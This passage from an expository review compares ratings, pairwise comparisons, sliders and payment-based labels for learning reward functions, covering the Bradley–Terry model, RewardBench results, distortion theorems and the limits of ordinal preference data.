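This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip. Calling a clip good therefore means preferring it to an imaginary clip that just meets the person's standard. Every rating uses the same imaginary clip, so the ratings also rank the clips against each other. If a person rates 100 clips and calls half of them good, each of the 50 good clips ranks above each of the 50 bad ones, so 100 answers give 2,500 ordered pairs. But the pairs are only reliable if the person's standard stays the same throughout, and White and colleagues expect fatigue and wandering attention to disturb it.

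The rescaling also weakens the argument about two bad clips. Adding a constant to every predicted return, or doubling them all, does not change the probabilities, so the learned reward still has no absolute level. "Bad" means only "low among the clips this person has rated". Two clips of dropped cups do end up near the bottom, which a tie between them would not achieve by itself. But if the person calls every clip bad, as may well happen early in training, the ratings don't show which clips were less bad, while comparisons would still put them in order.

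White and colleagues first tested the method with simulated raters, which derived error-free ratings and comparisons from the task's true reward. On Walker, a simulated walking robot, each method received 1,000 labels, and ratings in five or six classes beat comparisons. On the four-legged Quadruped, with 2,000 labels, ratings in two or three classes beat comparisons, but adding classes made the results worse. A developer who doesn't know the right number of classes beforehand can't count on ratings doing better.

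They then recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Seven taught a simulated "Cheetah" to run, seven taught a "Swimmer" to swim, and six taught a one-legged "Hopper" to do a backflip. Everyone spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order. The two methods did about equally well on Cheetah, and ratings did better on Swimmer. The backflip had no reward to measure, so the researchers judged it from videos and thought the best flip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

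This evidence is thin because, with seven people per task, one person can shift the average considerably. One participant's ratings produced a Cheetah with a final reward below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. White and colleagues suggest that this person may not have understood the task. They also report that ratings did better on both tasks when averaged over the three most successful participants, but they chose those participants after seeing the results. However, an earlier trial suggests that the study may have underestimated ratings. The participants rated clips in two classes, but when one of the researchers tried two to eight classes on Cheetah, with three runs for each number, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

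The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took roughly 60% longer than a rating. On Cheetah, where many pairs looked almost alike, it took more than twice as long. Most participants also found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although on the whole they liked the two methods equally. But they got through more clips per minute by comparing, since each comparison covers two clips and 8.7 comparisons cover more than 17. The Mechanical Turk workers had also got through the same material faster by comparing.

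### A slider between two clips

A person comparing two trajectories can also say how much better one is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice between two trajectories with a slider that runs from a strong preference for the first to a strong preference for the second, with no preference in the middle.

Their robot assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or the kind of drink it serves, and it has to work out the weights. If the person says only that they prefer trajectory P to Q, the robot can rule out all weights under which Q would earn more. This leaves every set of weights on one side of a plane. A slider position of ψ, between −1 and 1, implies in addition that

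r(P) − r(Q) = ψ · α · δ,

where δ is the largest gap between any two trajectories and α is the fraction of it at which the person already pushes the slider to the end. For given α and δ, the weights now have to lie on a plane and not merely on one side of it. Wilde and colleagues prove that, for noiseless answers to the same questions, the worst possible error with the slider is never larger than with plain choices.

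People's answers are noisy, so two studies tested the methods with participants who watched online videos of a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm, serving a drink. Participants had preferences about the drink, the speed, the height of the path, the orientation of a pan and whether the robot moved the drink over the pan or behind it. For each method, they answered ten questions, either with a 21-position slider or by choosing "A", "B" or "about equal". In the first study, with 18 people, the robot picked the pairs at random, but the same people also used the slider on pairs chosen to be informative. In the second study, with 14 people, both methods used informative pairs.

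| Measure | Random pairs, slider | Random pairs, choice | Informative pairs, slider | Informative pairs, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten later slider answers | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Satisfaction with the final trajectory (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

With both ways of picking questions, the rewards learned from the slider predicted people's later answers significantly better than those learned from plain choices, but there was no significant difference in how satisfied people were with the trajectory the robot finally chose. In both studies, people found plain choices easier than the slider and no less expressive, which surprised the researchers.

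The later answers were slider positions, which could have favoured the slider. Wilde and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of the first study with three slider answers and three plain choices, and the slider still did better. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. If the logarithms are natural, a guess that treats all 21 positions as equally likely would score about −30. The robot scored about the same as that guess after ten slider answers, and well below it after ten plain choices.

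The simulations suggest why better prediction didn't bring higher satisfaction. In a driving task with ten features, after 20 informative questions, the learned weights matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.90 for the slider and 0.79 for plain choices, where 1 is a perfect match. But the best trajectory under the weights learned from plain choices earned 98% of the achievable reward, so the slider could add at most 2%. In the drinks study, the robot only had to find one good trajectory among 120, which it can do despite many small errors in the weights. Wilde and colleagues think a harder task might reveal a difference. In the first study, better questions raised satisfaction with the slider from 3.6 to 4.2, more than any difference between slider and choice.

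### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and comparisons of the same language model answers often disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each of 5,200 instructions. Human annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and independently compared pairs of answers, which they could also call equal. GPT-3.5 did the same. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the comparisons in 58% of 500 human cases and 59.4% of 42,000 GPT-3.5 cases.

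For comparison, two people choosing at random among the three responses would disagree in 67% of cases. But the 58% also includes cases where the scores were tied and the comparison was not, or the reverse, which aren't contradictions in the ordinary sense. People also don't agree well with one another when the procedure stays the same. When a fourth annotator judged pairs that three others had compared, agreement was only 62.7%, even though Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side had said "equal". So part of the 58% reflects the difficulty of the judgements. The pairs with conflicting labels were also closer in quality than the others.

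Some of the disagreement seems to come from the procedure. In one case, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. They may notice an error only when they see the answer next to one that lacks it.

Ratings and comparisons barely conflicted in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and scored each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then said which answer was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged each pair. The strength of the preference, averaged over the people who agreed most closely, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores.

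The procedure makes such consistency likely. The annotators saw both answers while scoring, so their ratings were already partly comparisons, and they compared the answers immediately afterwards, when they could still remember their scores. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, asked for each score independently of the other answers. Together, the two studies suggest that seeing the alternatives side by side matters a lot, whether people then give ratings or comparisons.

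The annotators could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call them equally good. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. As in the circle task, people could see differences between equally scored options when they had to choose.

### Reward models trained on both

HelpSteer2-Preference allowed a direct test because the ratings and comparisons covered the same answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or had no clear overall preference, which left 6,766 comparisons for training. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts where a model must score the better of two answers higher. The hard conversations in the table are a part of RewardBench where both answers are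 good but one is better.

| Training labels | RewardBench, overall | Hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Ratings, then comparisons (direction only) | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons (weighted by strength) | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The weighted versions multiply the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the annotators found one answer slightly better, better or much better. Plain comparisons came last, although the benchmark itself consists of comparisons. Weighting the comparisons by strength closed most of the gap to ratings, and combining ratings with weighted comparisons did best. A further adjustment called ExPO raised the combined model's score to 94.1, ahead of more than 140 other reward models in October 2024.

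The differences are small. With 2,985 prompts, chance gives each overall score an uncertainty of about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted comparisons is too small to be meaningful. The 1.5-point gap between ratings and plain comparisons is larger but still not conclusive. When Wang and colleagues derived comparisons from the existing scores to save effort, the reward models were noticeably weaker. Developers who want to train on comparisons apparently do better to collect them directly.

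The choice of test can affect whether comparisons or ratings appear to be the better training data. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote several answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When they compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model's picks raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the rating-trained model's. When they scored each answer separately, the rating-trained model did slightly better, with a gain of 5 points against 4. Each model therefore did better under the test that matched its training. A test that uses only comparisons may favour systems trained on comparisons for reasons that have little to do with quality.

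The same choice arises when language models act as judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score the same answer ten times and found that at least one score in five differed from the most frequent one. The scores were also too generous, with two of the judges giving averages between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison. Showing the judge both answers can help, but it brings other errors. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) describes judges that change their verdict when the two texts swap places, and judges that prefer a first text to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about every pair in both orders and counted a reversal as a tie. A pairwise judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. Wang and colleagues trained models to read two answers together and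 name the better one. These models reached 90.0 on RewardBench, or 88.1 if they also wrote out their reasons, while the model trained to score answers singly reached 93.0.

### Comparing agents step by step

Comparisons can also be used to evaluate systems that are already trained. The usual measure for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, is the success rate. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) examined five families of benchmarks, including software engineering, office work and text adventures, with 12 to 54 models in each dataset. When two agents attempted the same task, both succeeded or both failed in roughly 75% of cases, so the result did not distinguish them. Diaz's method of comparing whole trajectories reduced the share of ties to roughly 35%.

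A formula, rather than a person or model judge, computes these preferences from how quickly each agent made progress, on the assumption that reaching the same point sooner is better. For each level of completion, the program finds the step at which each agent first reached it. One version, return-paired preference, credits each stretch of progress to the agent that completed it first and weights the stretches by their length. Another, lexicographic return, starts at full success and works down until it finds a level that one agent reached before the other.

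Suppose agent A completes 75% of a task by step 6 and finishes at step 20, while agent B completes 75% by step 9 and finishes at step 15. Their success rates are tied. Lexicographic return favours B, which finished first. Under return-paired preference, A wins three quarters of the task and B the last quarter, so the result is

0.75 · (+1) + 0.25 · (−1) = +0.5

in favour of A. The two formulas break the same tie in opposite directions. Which is right depends on whether partial progress has any value to the user, and the trajectories can't settle that.

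Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the additional data, not from comparing. Replacing success or failure with the share of the task completed, which is still a score for a single trajectory, already cuts ties from about 75% to 50%. Information about timing accounts for the rest. Comparing task by task does prevent one error that can arise from averaging each agent's results separately. In an example from Diaz, agent A solves all five tasks in 7.2 steps on average, and agent B solves four of them in 7.75. A looks better on both measures, but B was faster on four of the five tasks. A's average is lower because it includes the fifth task, which A solved in one step and B failed.

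### When a program plays the evaluator

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a much broader test than White or Wilde. They trained agents on six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between such groups. They trained each reward model on about 10,000 examples and repeated the experiments with five datasets. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the environments, and the two kinds based on descriptions generally did best. Metz and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior.

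A program that knew the true reward produced all of these labels. It rated clips by dividing the range of returns into ten equal steps. It compared two clips by checking which had the higher return, and it left out pairs whose returns were almost equal. It simulated human error by perturbing the underlying rewards and deriving wrong answers from them. Because the program's comparisons were based on a score for each clip, the experiment can't show whether people's direct comparisons are more accurate than their ratings.

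A simulation can just as easily assume that comparisons are more accurate than scores. In one experiment from the bachelor's thesis *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Makarov (2024) added random errors to the simulated scores, while the simulated comparisons always favoured the trajectory with the higher true reward. The programmer of a simulation chooses how noisy each kind of label is and so largely decides which does better.

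Descriptions succeeded for a similar reason. The program labelled each group of situations and actions with its average true reward, which is close to giving the agent the reward function. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such labels would be hard to collect from people and call for studies with human evaluators.

Results from simulated evaluators can also differ from results with real ones. Wilde and colleagues estimated from a pilot with three people that slider answers have a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. In their driving simulation with an error of 0.3, slider answers were hardly better than plain choices for predicting later answers. They report the same pattern in a simulated version of the drinks task. With real people, slider answers were much better for prediction than plain choices. Wilde and colleagues suspect their model of the noise is inaccurate.

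The simulations are more useful for questions that don't depend on how people err. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward followed the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agents performed well below the level that training on the true reward achieves. In Humanoid, the match was worse, but some agents came close to expert level. This weak relationship is a reason for caution about RewardBench, which tests the reward model and not a system trained on it. It also limits a theoretical argument for comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections, because a comparison can relate any two trajectories,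 not just those that start in the same situation. But in Metz and colleagues' tests, demonstrations produced the best agent for Swimmer.

In the tests with human labels, knowing how strongly people preferred one option improved prediction. Sliders predicted people's later answers better than plain choices did, and reward models improved when Wang and colleagues added strength to their comparisons. Plain comparisons produced clearly better systems than ratings only in tests where the judges of the final result were also comparing. The evidence for finely graded ratings of robot behaviour is much weaker. White's participants only rated clips as good or bad, so the evidence for ratings with more than two levels comes from simulated raters and from one researcher rating a running Cheetah.

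## What does a comparison leave out?

A developer has two versions of a chatbot and three test prompts. Version A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice. Version B repeats the error, but its answers to the other two prompts have better spelling and a nicer style. Someone who compares the answers prompt by prompt prefers A once and B twice, so B ranks higher if the developer counts wins.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use an example like this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. They value the medical correction at 100 and each of B's improvements at 0.2, which puts A ahead by 99.6 even though it lost on two of the three prompts. The person made no mistake in the comparisons, but each answer showed only which response they preferred. The choice between the models depends on preference strength, meaning how much better one alternative is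 than the other.

If the developer could combine A's medical answer with B's other two, strength wouldn't matter, because the order is enough to pick the best answer to each prompt. But a language model produces all its answers from one set of parameters, and an adjustment that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during a training run with DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. The average loss fell as it should, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose above its starting value. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also creates trade-offs, because it limits the total change, so improving one answer leaves less room to improve others.

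The strength of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the coffee robot can take a shortcut, which ends in a perfect delivery half the time and a dropped cup the other half, or a detour, on which it always spills a little. Everyone prefers a perfect delivery to a spill and a spill to a dropped cup. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, the shortcut is worth 0.25 on average and the robot should take it. If they are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, the shortcut is worth −0.25 on average and the detour is better. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so ranking them isn't enough to choose the route. The numbers come from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), which is otherwise much more favourable to comparisons.

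### The same comparisons, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons of answers to the same prompt can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. This holds however many comparisons the algorithm learns from.

The proof is short. Take two models that differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem. The first model gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better poem. A hospital and a publisher each want to choose one of them:

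| | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 1 | First |
| Publisher | 1 | 5 | Second |

The hospital and the publisher agree on which medical answer is better and which poem is better, so they give identical answers to every comparison. An algorithm that receives identical data selects the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

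Whitfill and Slocum have in mind a single developer whose priorities the comparisons don't reveal. The proof uses two customers, but the theorem isn't about finding a compromise between them, since each could have a separate model.

They also work out what the algorithm would need to know. If preferences between models satisfy four standard axioms from economics, the value of a model π is

Σ_x Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y),

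the reward of each answer y to each prompt x, weighted by how likely the model is to give it. Two reward functions r and r′ always lead to the same choice of model exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

Comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, but this does no harm because the term b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. The factor a, however, must be the same for every prompt, and comparisons without noise don't guarantee this. If we multiply all rewards for medical answers by 5 and leave the rewards for poems alone, every comparison comes out the same, so the data don't give different prompts a common unit of reward.

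Ordinary ratings don't automatically measure how much better one answer is than another either. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as one rated 5. A person might also give the two medical answers a 5 and a 3 and the two poems the same scores, because they judge each answer by what they expect for that prompt.

We could get a common unit by asking which of two improvements matters more, the one to the medical answer or the one to the poem. The reply is still only an order, but it connects the two prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that a ranking of differences can, under reasonable assumptions, determine all the values except for the choice of zero point and unit. People could also compare whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone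 might need weeks to decide between two chatbots such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

### Strength from disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model seems to get around the theorem, since it estimates how far apart two answers are from how often people disagree about them. If people never made mistakes, they would choose the better answer every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better, and the model could not estimate the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains more generally that removing this kind of noise from comparisons reduces the information they contain about the reward from cardinal to ordinal.

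Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose an answer is a poor measure of how much the choice matters. Suppose one pair of answers differs only in an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs. If 99 out of 100 people do, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6, in each.

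How often people prefer one answer to another mainly measures how easily they can tell which is better. This goes back to Thurstone, whose scale used the fluctuation of people's judgements as its unit. A spelling error is easy to see, so a model can mistake a small difference in quality for a large one. It can also miss a large difference. People without medical training might split evenly between two recommended doses of a drug because they don't know which is right, and the model would then treat the doses as equally good.

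Even if the Bradley–Terry model were correct, comparisons couldn't measure very large gaps in practice. Suppose the medical correction matters 500 times as much as the spelling, as in the example with 100 and 0.2. If the gap for spelling is 4.6, the gap for the medical advice is about 2,300, and the chance that a given person prefers the dangerous answer is about e⁻²³⁰⁰. No survey could distinguish this from a gap of 20. Occasional slips, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for, lower the largest measurable gap further, because people will sometimes pick the worse option by mistake however bad it is.

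Most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so developers rarely know how often people would prefer one answer to the other. The reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from similar pairs. If answers with spelling errors and answers with dangerous advice both almost always lose, those pairs provide little evidence that one fault is worse than the other.

### When comparisons are enough

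Wang, Liu and Jin had reached a nearly opposite conclusion two years before. They asked whether it is harder to learn from comparisons than from rewards, and proved that under certain assumptions it is hardly harder at all. They write the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ as

σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)),

where σ, the link function, turns a difference in reward into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic curve. Their result has three main conditions:

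- The true reward is among the functions that the program considers.
- The program knows the link function.
- The slope of the link function stays above some positive number α over the whole range of possible gaps, so that a larger gap always makes a noticeable difference to the frequency.

The program picks one trajectory as a fixed reference. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, people compare it with the reference many times, and the program uses the curve to convert the share of answers that favour it into a difference in reward. If 88% favour the new trajectory, for example, its reward is about 2 higher than the reference's. The program also keeps track of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. If these roughly agree on a new trajectory's reward, it uses their value without asking anyone. The learning algorithm needs the same number of attempts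 at the task as it would with real rewards. The number of questions to people depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate it has to be, and doesn't rise with the number of attempts.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because Whitfill and Slocum assume that a comparison always gets the same answer, while Wang, Liu and Jin use the variation in repeated answers. They also prove that their assumptions can't simply be dropped. The robot's shortcut is their counterexample for a link function without enough slope, where everyone always picks the better outcome and so every frequency is 100%.

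A second counterexample involves an unknown link function, the curve that relates gaps in value to choice probabilities. Suppose people prefer a first outcome to a second 70% of the time, the second to a third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. A logistic curve fits these figures with gaps of 0.85 and 1.39, and a different curve fits them equally well with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose the system must then choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the best outcome is at least 62% under the first pair of gaps, or 60% under the second. At 61%, the system should take the gamble under the second pair but not the first, and further comparisons of the same three outcomes won't show which pair is right.

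Meeting the condition on the slope can also require many questions, because the number in their bound grows with 1/α². Under the Bradley–Terry model, this factor is about 91 if no gap exceeds 2, about 22,600 if gaps can reach 5, and about 485 million if they can reach 10. These figures come from an upper bound, and a better method may need far fewer questions. But they fit the earlier observation that lopsided comparisons contain little information, and the cases where strength matters most, such as dangerous medical advice, are often lopsided.

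### Queries as voters

How much can a developer lose by not knowing the strengths? Voting theory has a measure for this, because a ranked ballot has the same gap. It shows whom a voter prefers but not how much they care. *Distortion* is the ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility of the option that the method selects,

where utility is a number for how good an option is for a voter. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the selected option provides a third of what was possible. When people speak of the distortion of a voting rule, they mean its worst case over all utilities that voters might have.

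*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) applies this measure to language models by treating queries as voters and strategies as candidates. It assumes that a model acquires a fixed set of strategies in its initial training, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that later training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. Because the model can't recognise the ideal strategy for each query, many queries have to share one, much as the voters in a district share a representative.

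The following example is along the lines of one of theirs. A model has to use the same strategy for three queries:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C is almost as good as the best strategy on every query and has the highest total, but it never comes first, and A wins more comparisons. When standard RLHF must select a single strategy, it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that selects the alternative with the most pairwise wins, so it would pick A, for a distortion of 2.7/2, or 1.35. A different way of counting the comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because they would all be the same if C were worth only 0.1 on each query, and then A would be the right choice.

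In their main theorem, Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least proportional to √m, where m is the number of strategies. This holds even if the comparisons are noiseless, unlimited and collected during training. The theorem assumes far more possible queries than strategies or ways for the model to tell queries apart.

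An example with 100 strategies shows the idea of the proof. The queries fall into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 works best for the first group, strategy 2 for the second, and so on up to strategy 10. The algorithm receives these preferences and sets how often to use each strategy. Since the frequencies can't add up to more than 100%, at least one of these ten strategies is used 10% of the time or less.

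Now suppose that this neglected strategy is essential for its own group. Those queries have a utility of 1 with it and practically 0 with any other. The remaining queries hardly care and get about 0.01 from any strategy. Tiny differences keep all the preferences as they were, so the algorithm had no way of knowing. With a share of exactly 10%, the trained model's average utility is

0.1 · 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.019.

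If it had always used the neglected strategy, the average would have been

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.109,

which is 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

These are worst cases. In the proof, the utilities are chosen after the algorithm has made its decision, so that the decision turns out badly. This shows that comparisons alone can't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't establish how often real training goes wrong or by how much. We also can't put a number into the formula for a real language model, because nobody has counted its strategies.

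### Does noise rescue the voters?

The theorem assumes noiseless answers, and we have seen that noise can reveal strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that with many repeated answers from one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and the distortion would be 1. (They mainly study voters in the usual sense, people with different tastes, for whom some distortion is unavoidable.)

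Zhao and colleagues reply that developers mostly have no way to check whether people's errors follow such a model. They would also have to know the exact relationship between noise and strength beforehand, as Wang, Liu and Jin had already pointed out. In a further theorem they show that a small change to the formula is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose people choose strategy i over strategy j with probability

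u_i / (u_i + u_j),

where u is the utility. The Bradley–Terry model in its usual form has exp(u) in place of u. For this version, the distortion can grow in proportion to m itself.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two utilities. The better strategy wins 67% of the time whether the utilities are 1 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. Repeated answers therefore show how the strategies compare on one query, but not whether that query matters fifty times as much as another. In the usual version, the answers determine the utilities on a query except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the choice of strategy.

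The second theorem, which includes noise, gives a larger bound than the first (m rather than √m), but Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a restriction that the second theorem drops. The first theorem holds even if the utilities on each query add up to 1, which prevents one query from mattering far more than another overall.

They suspect that the problem particularly affects reasoning. A model that often backtracks, or goes back to check its work, wastes time on easy questions but makes fewer errors on hard ones, so it resembles strategy C. To see how annotators would treat this habit, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases, whether it received detailed instructions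 or only a request to pick the better response.

A simulated annotator's choices aren't strong evidence of what people would prefer. The preference was also reasonable, since both answers were correct and one was shorter. It would do harm only if a model trained on it learned to stop checking its work even on questions that need it. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on these preferences.

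Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could tell annotators to call answers equal unless one is significantly better, which works if the task only needs a rough division into good and bad. Or they could add a few cardinal judgements, for instance by having annotators flag especially bad answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting theory result by Georgios Amanatidis and others that distortion can stay below a fixed limit for any number of candidates, m, if the number of cardinal questions grows with the square of log m. So most of the data could still be comparisons.

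### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common unit. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whatever the prompt. They showed people two answers to a prompt and asked them to pick the better one, then enter the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. This resembles the slider between two robot trajectories, except that the amounts are meant to be comparable across prompts. For part of the data, people instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement.

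Five labellers, a mix of students and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They reported that entering an amount made each judgement about 6% to 10% slower, though Whitfill and Slocum call these reports anecdotal. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation so that people who entered larger amounts would not dominate.

For training, they replaced the DPO loss with

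( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − w )²,

where w is the payment for the preferred answer y_w over the rejected answer y_l. The first two terms are the gap that the language model's own probabilities imply. DPO tries to widen this gap for every pair. The new loss stops at w, so a pair with a payment of 0.1 soon needs no more attention, while a pair with a payment of 6 continues to influence the training.

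Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge the models as a whole. Labellers compared and priced the answers, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 such cases, training with payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training with plain comparisons.

The two methods made the same choice in 353 of the cases, so the whole advantage comes from the other 48. In those, the payments led to an acceptable choice 44 times and the comparisons 16 times. (These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as acceptable if the labeller had no preference.) The test supports the theory, since the payments helped where strength and number of wins favoured different choices. But counting wins still gave the right answer in five cases out of six, which is far from the worst case.

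The size of the advantage is uncertain. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results. The people who stated the payments also judged the models, so the advantage may partly reflect consistency with their own earlier answers. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments for other goods, but a labeller pricing a correction to someone else's medical answer isn't in the position of a patient or a customer in a shop. In a separate check, the labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

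The results of full-scale training are much less clear. Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real data with each method. A larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the test pairs by whether they differed in substance or in style.

| Measure | Plain comparisons | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer chosen, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
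| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments shifted the model's successes from style to substance, as intended. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, the model trained with payments won about 55% more often, but still only 6% of the time. Both models chose the preferred answer in only about half of all pairs, barely better than chance. The figures depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the score for all pairs was 65% with payments and 50% without, and at β = 0.25 it was 34% for both. The payment-weighted score was higher with payments at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The two models performed practically the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

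Whitfill and Slocum also take their data as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that the model implies a logistic distribution of payments, whereas the actual distribution was more peaked and had thinner tails. However, the model only makes the noise around any one gap logistic, and doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair. Whitfill and Slocum also report that a model trained with payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO. This is a weak test, because the DPO model hadn't learned to predict payments. The argument about spelling errors and medical advice is more convincing than either result.

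### Signs of strength in existing data

Kaufmann and colleagues looked for information that developers may already have about how strong a preference is. When a preference is strong, people tend to decide faster, and different annotators are more likely to agree. The absolute values of these measures are unreliable, since a slow reader takes a long time over every pair. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use only the order of the values and, where necessary, compare them only within a group, such as one annotator's answers.

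Their method ranks whole comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and fits the ranking with the Plackett–Luce model. The gap R(winner) − R(loser) takes the place of an item's score. An imaginary item with a score of zero always comes last, which pushes every gap to be positive. Suppose the ranking puts the medical correction first, the spelling correction second and the imaginary item last. If the reward model assigns them gaps of 2 and 0.5, the probability of this ranking is

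e²/(e² + e^0.5 + 1) · e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.74 · 0.62 ≈ 46%.

If the gaps were reversed, it would be about 14%, so the fit favours a larger gap for the medical correction. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because both corrections won their comparisons.

Researchers tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of language model answers. A reward model trained using agreement among the four scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry, and it matched the ordinary result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times didn't help, possibly because they included the time annotators spent filling in reasons and other details.

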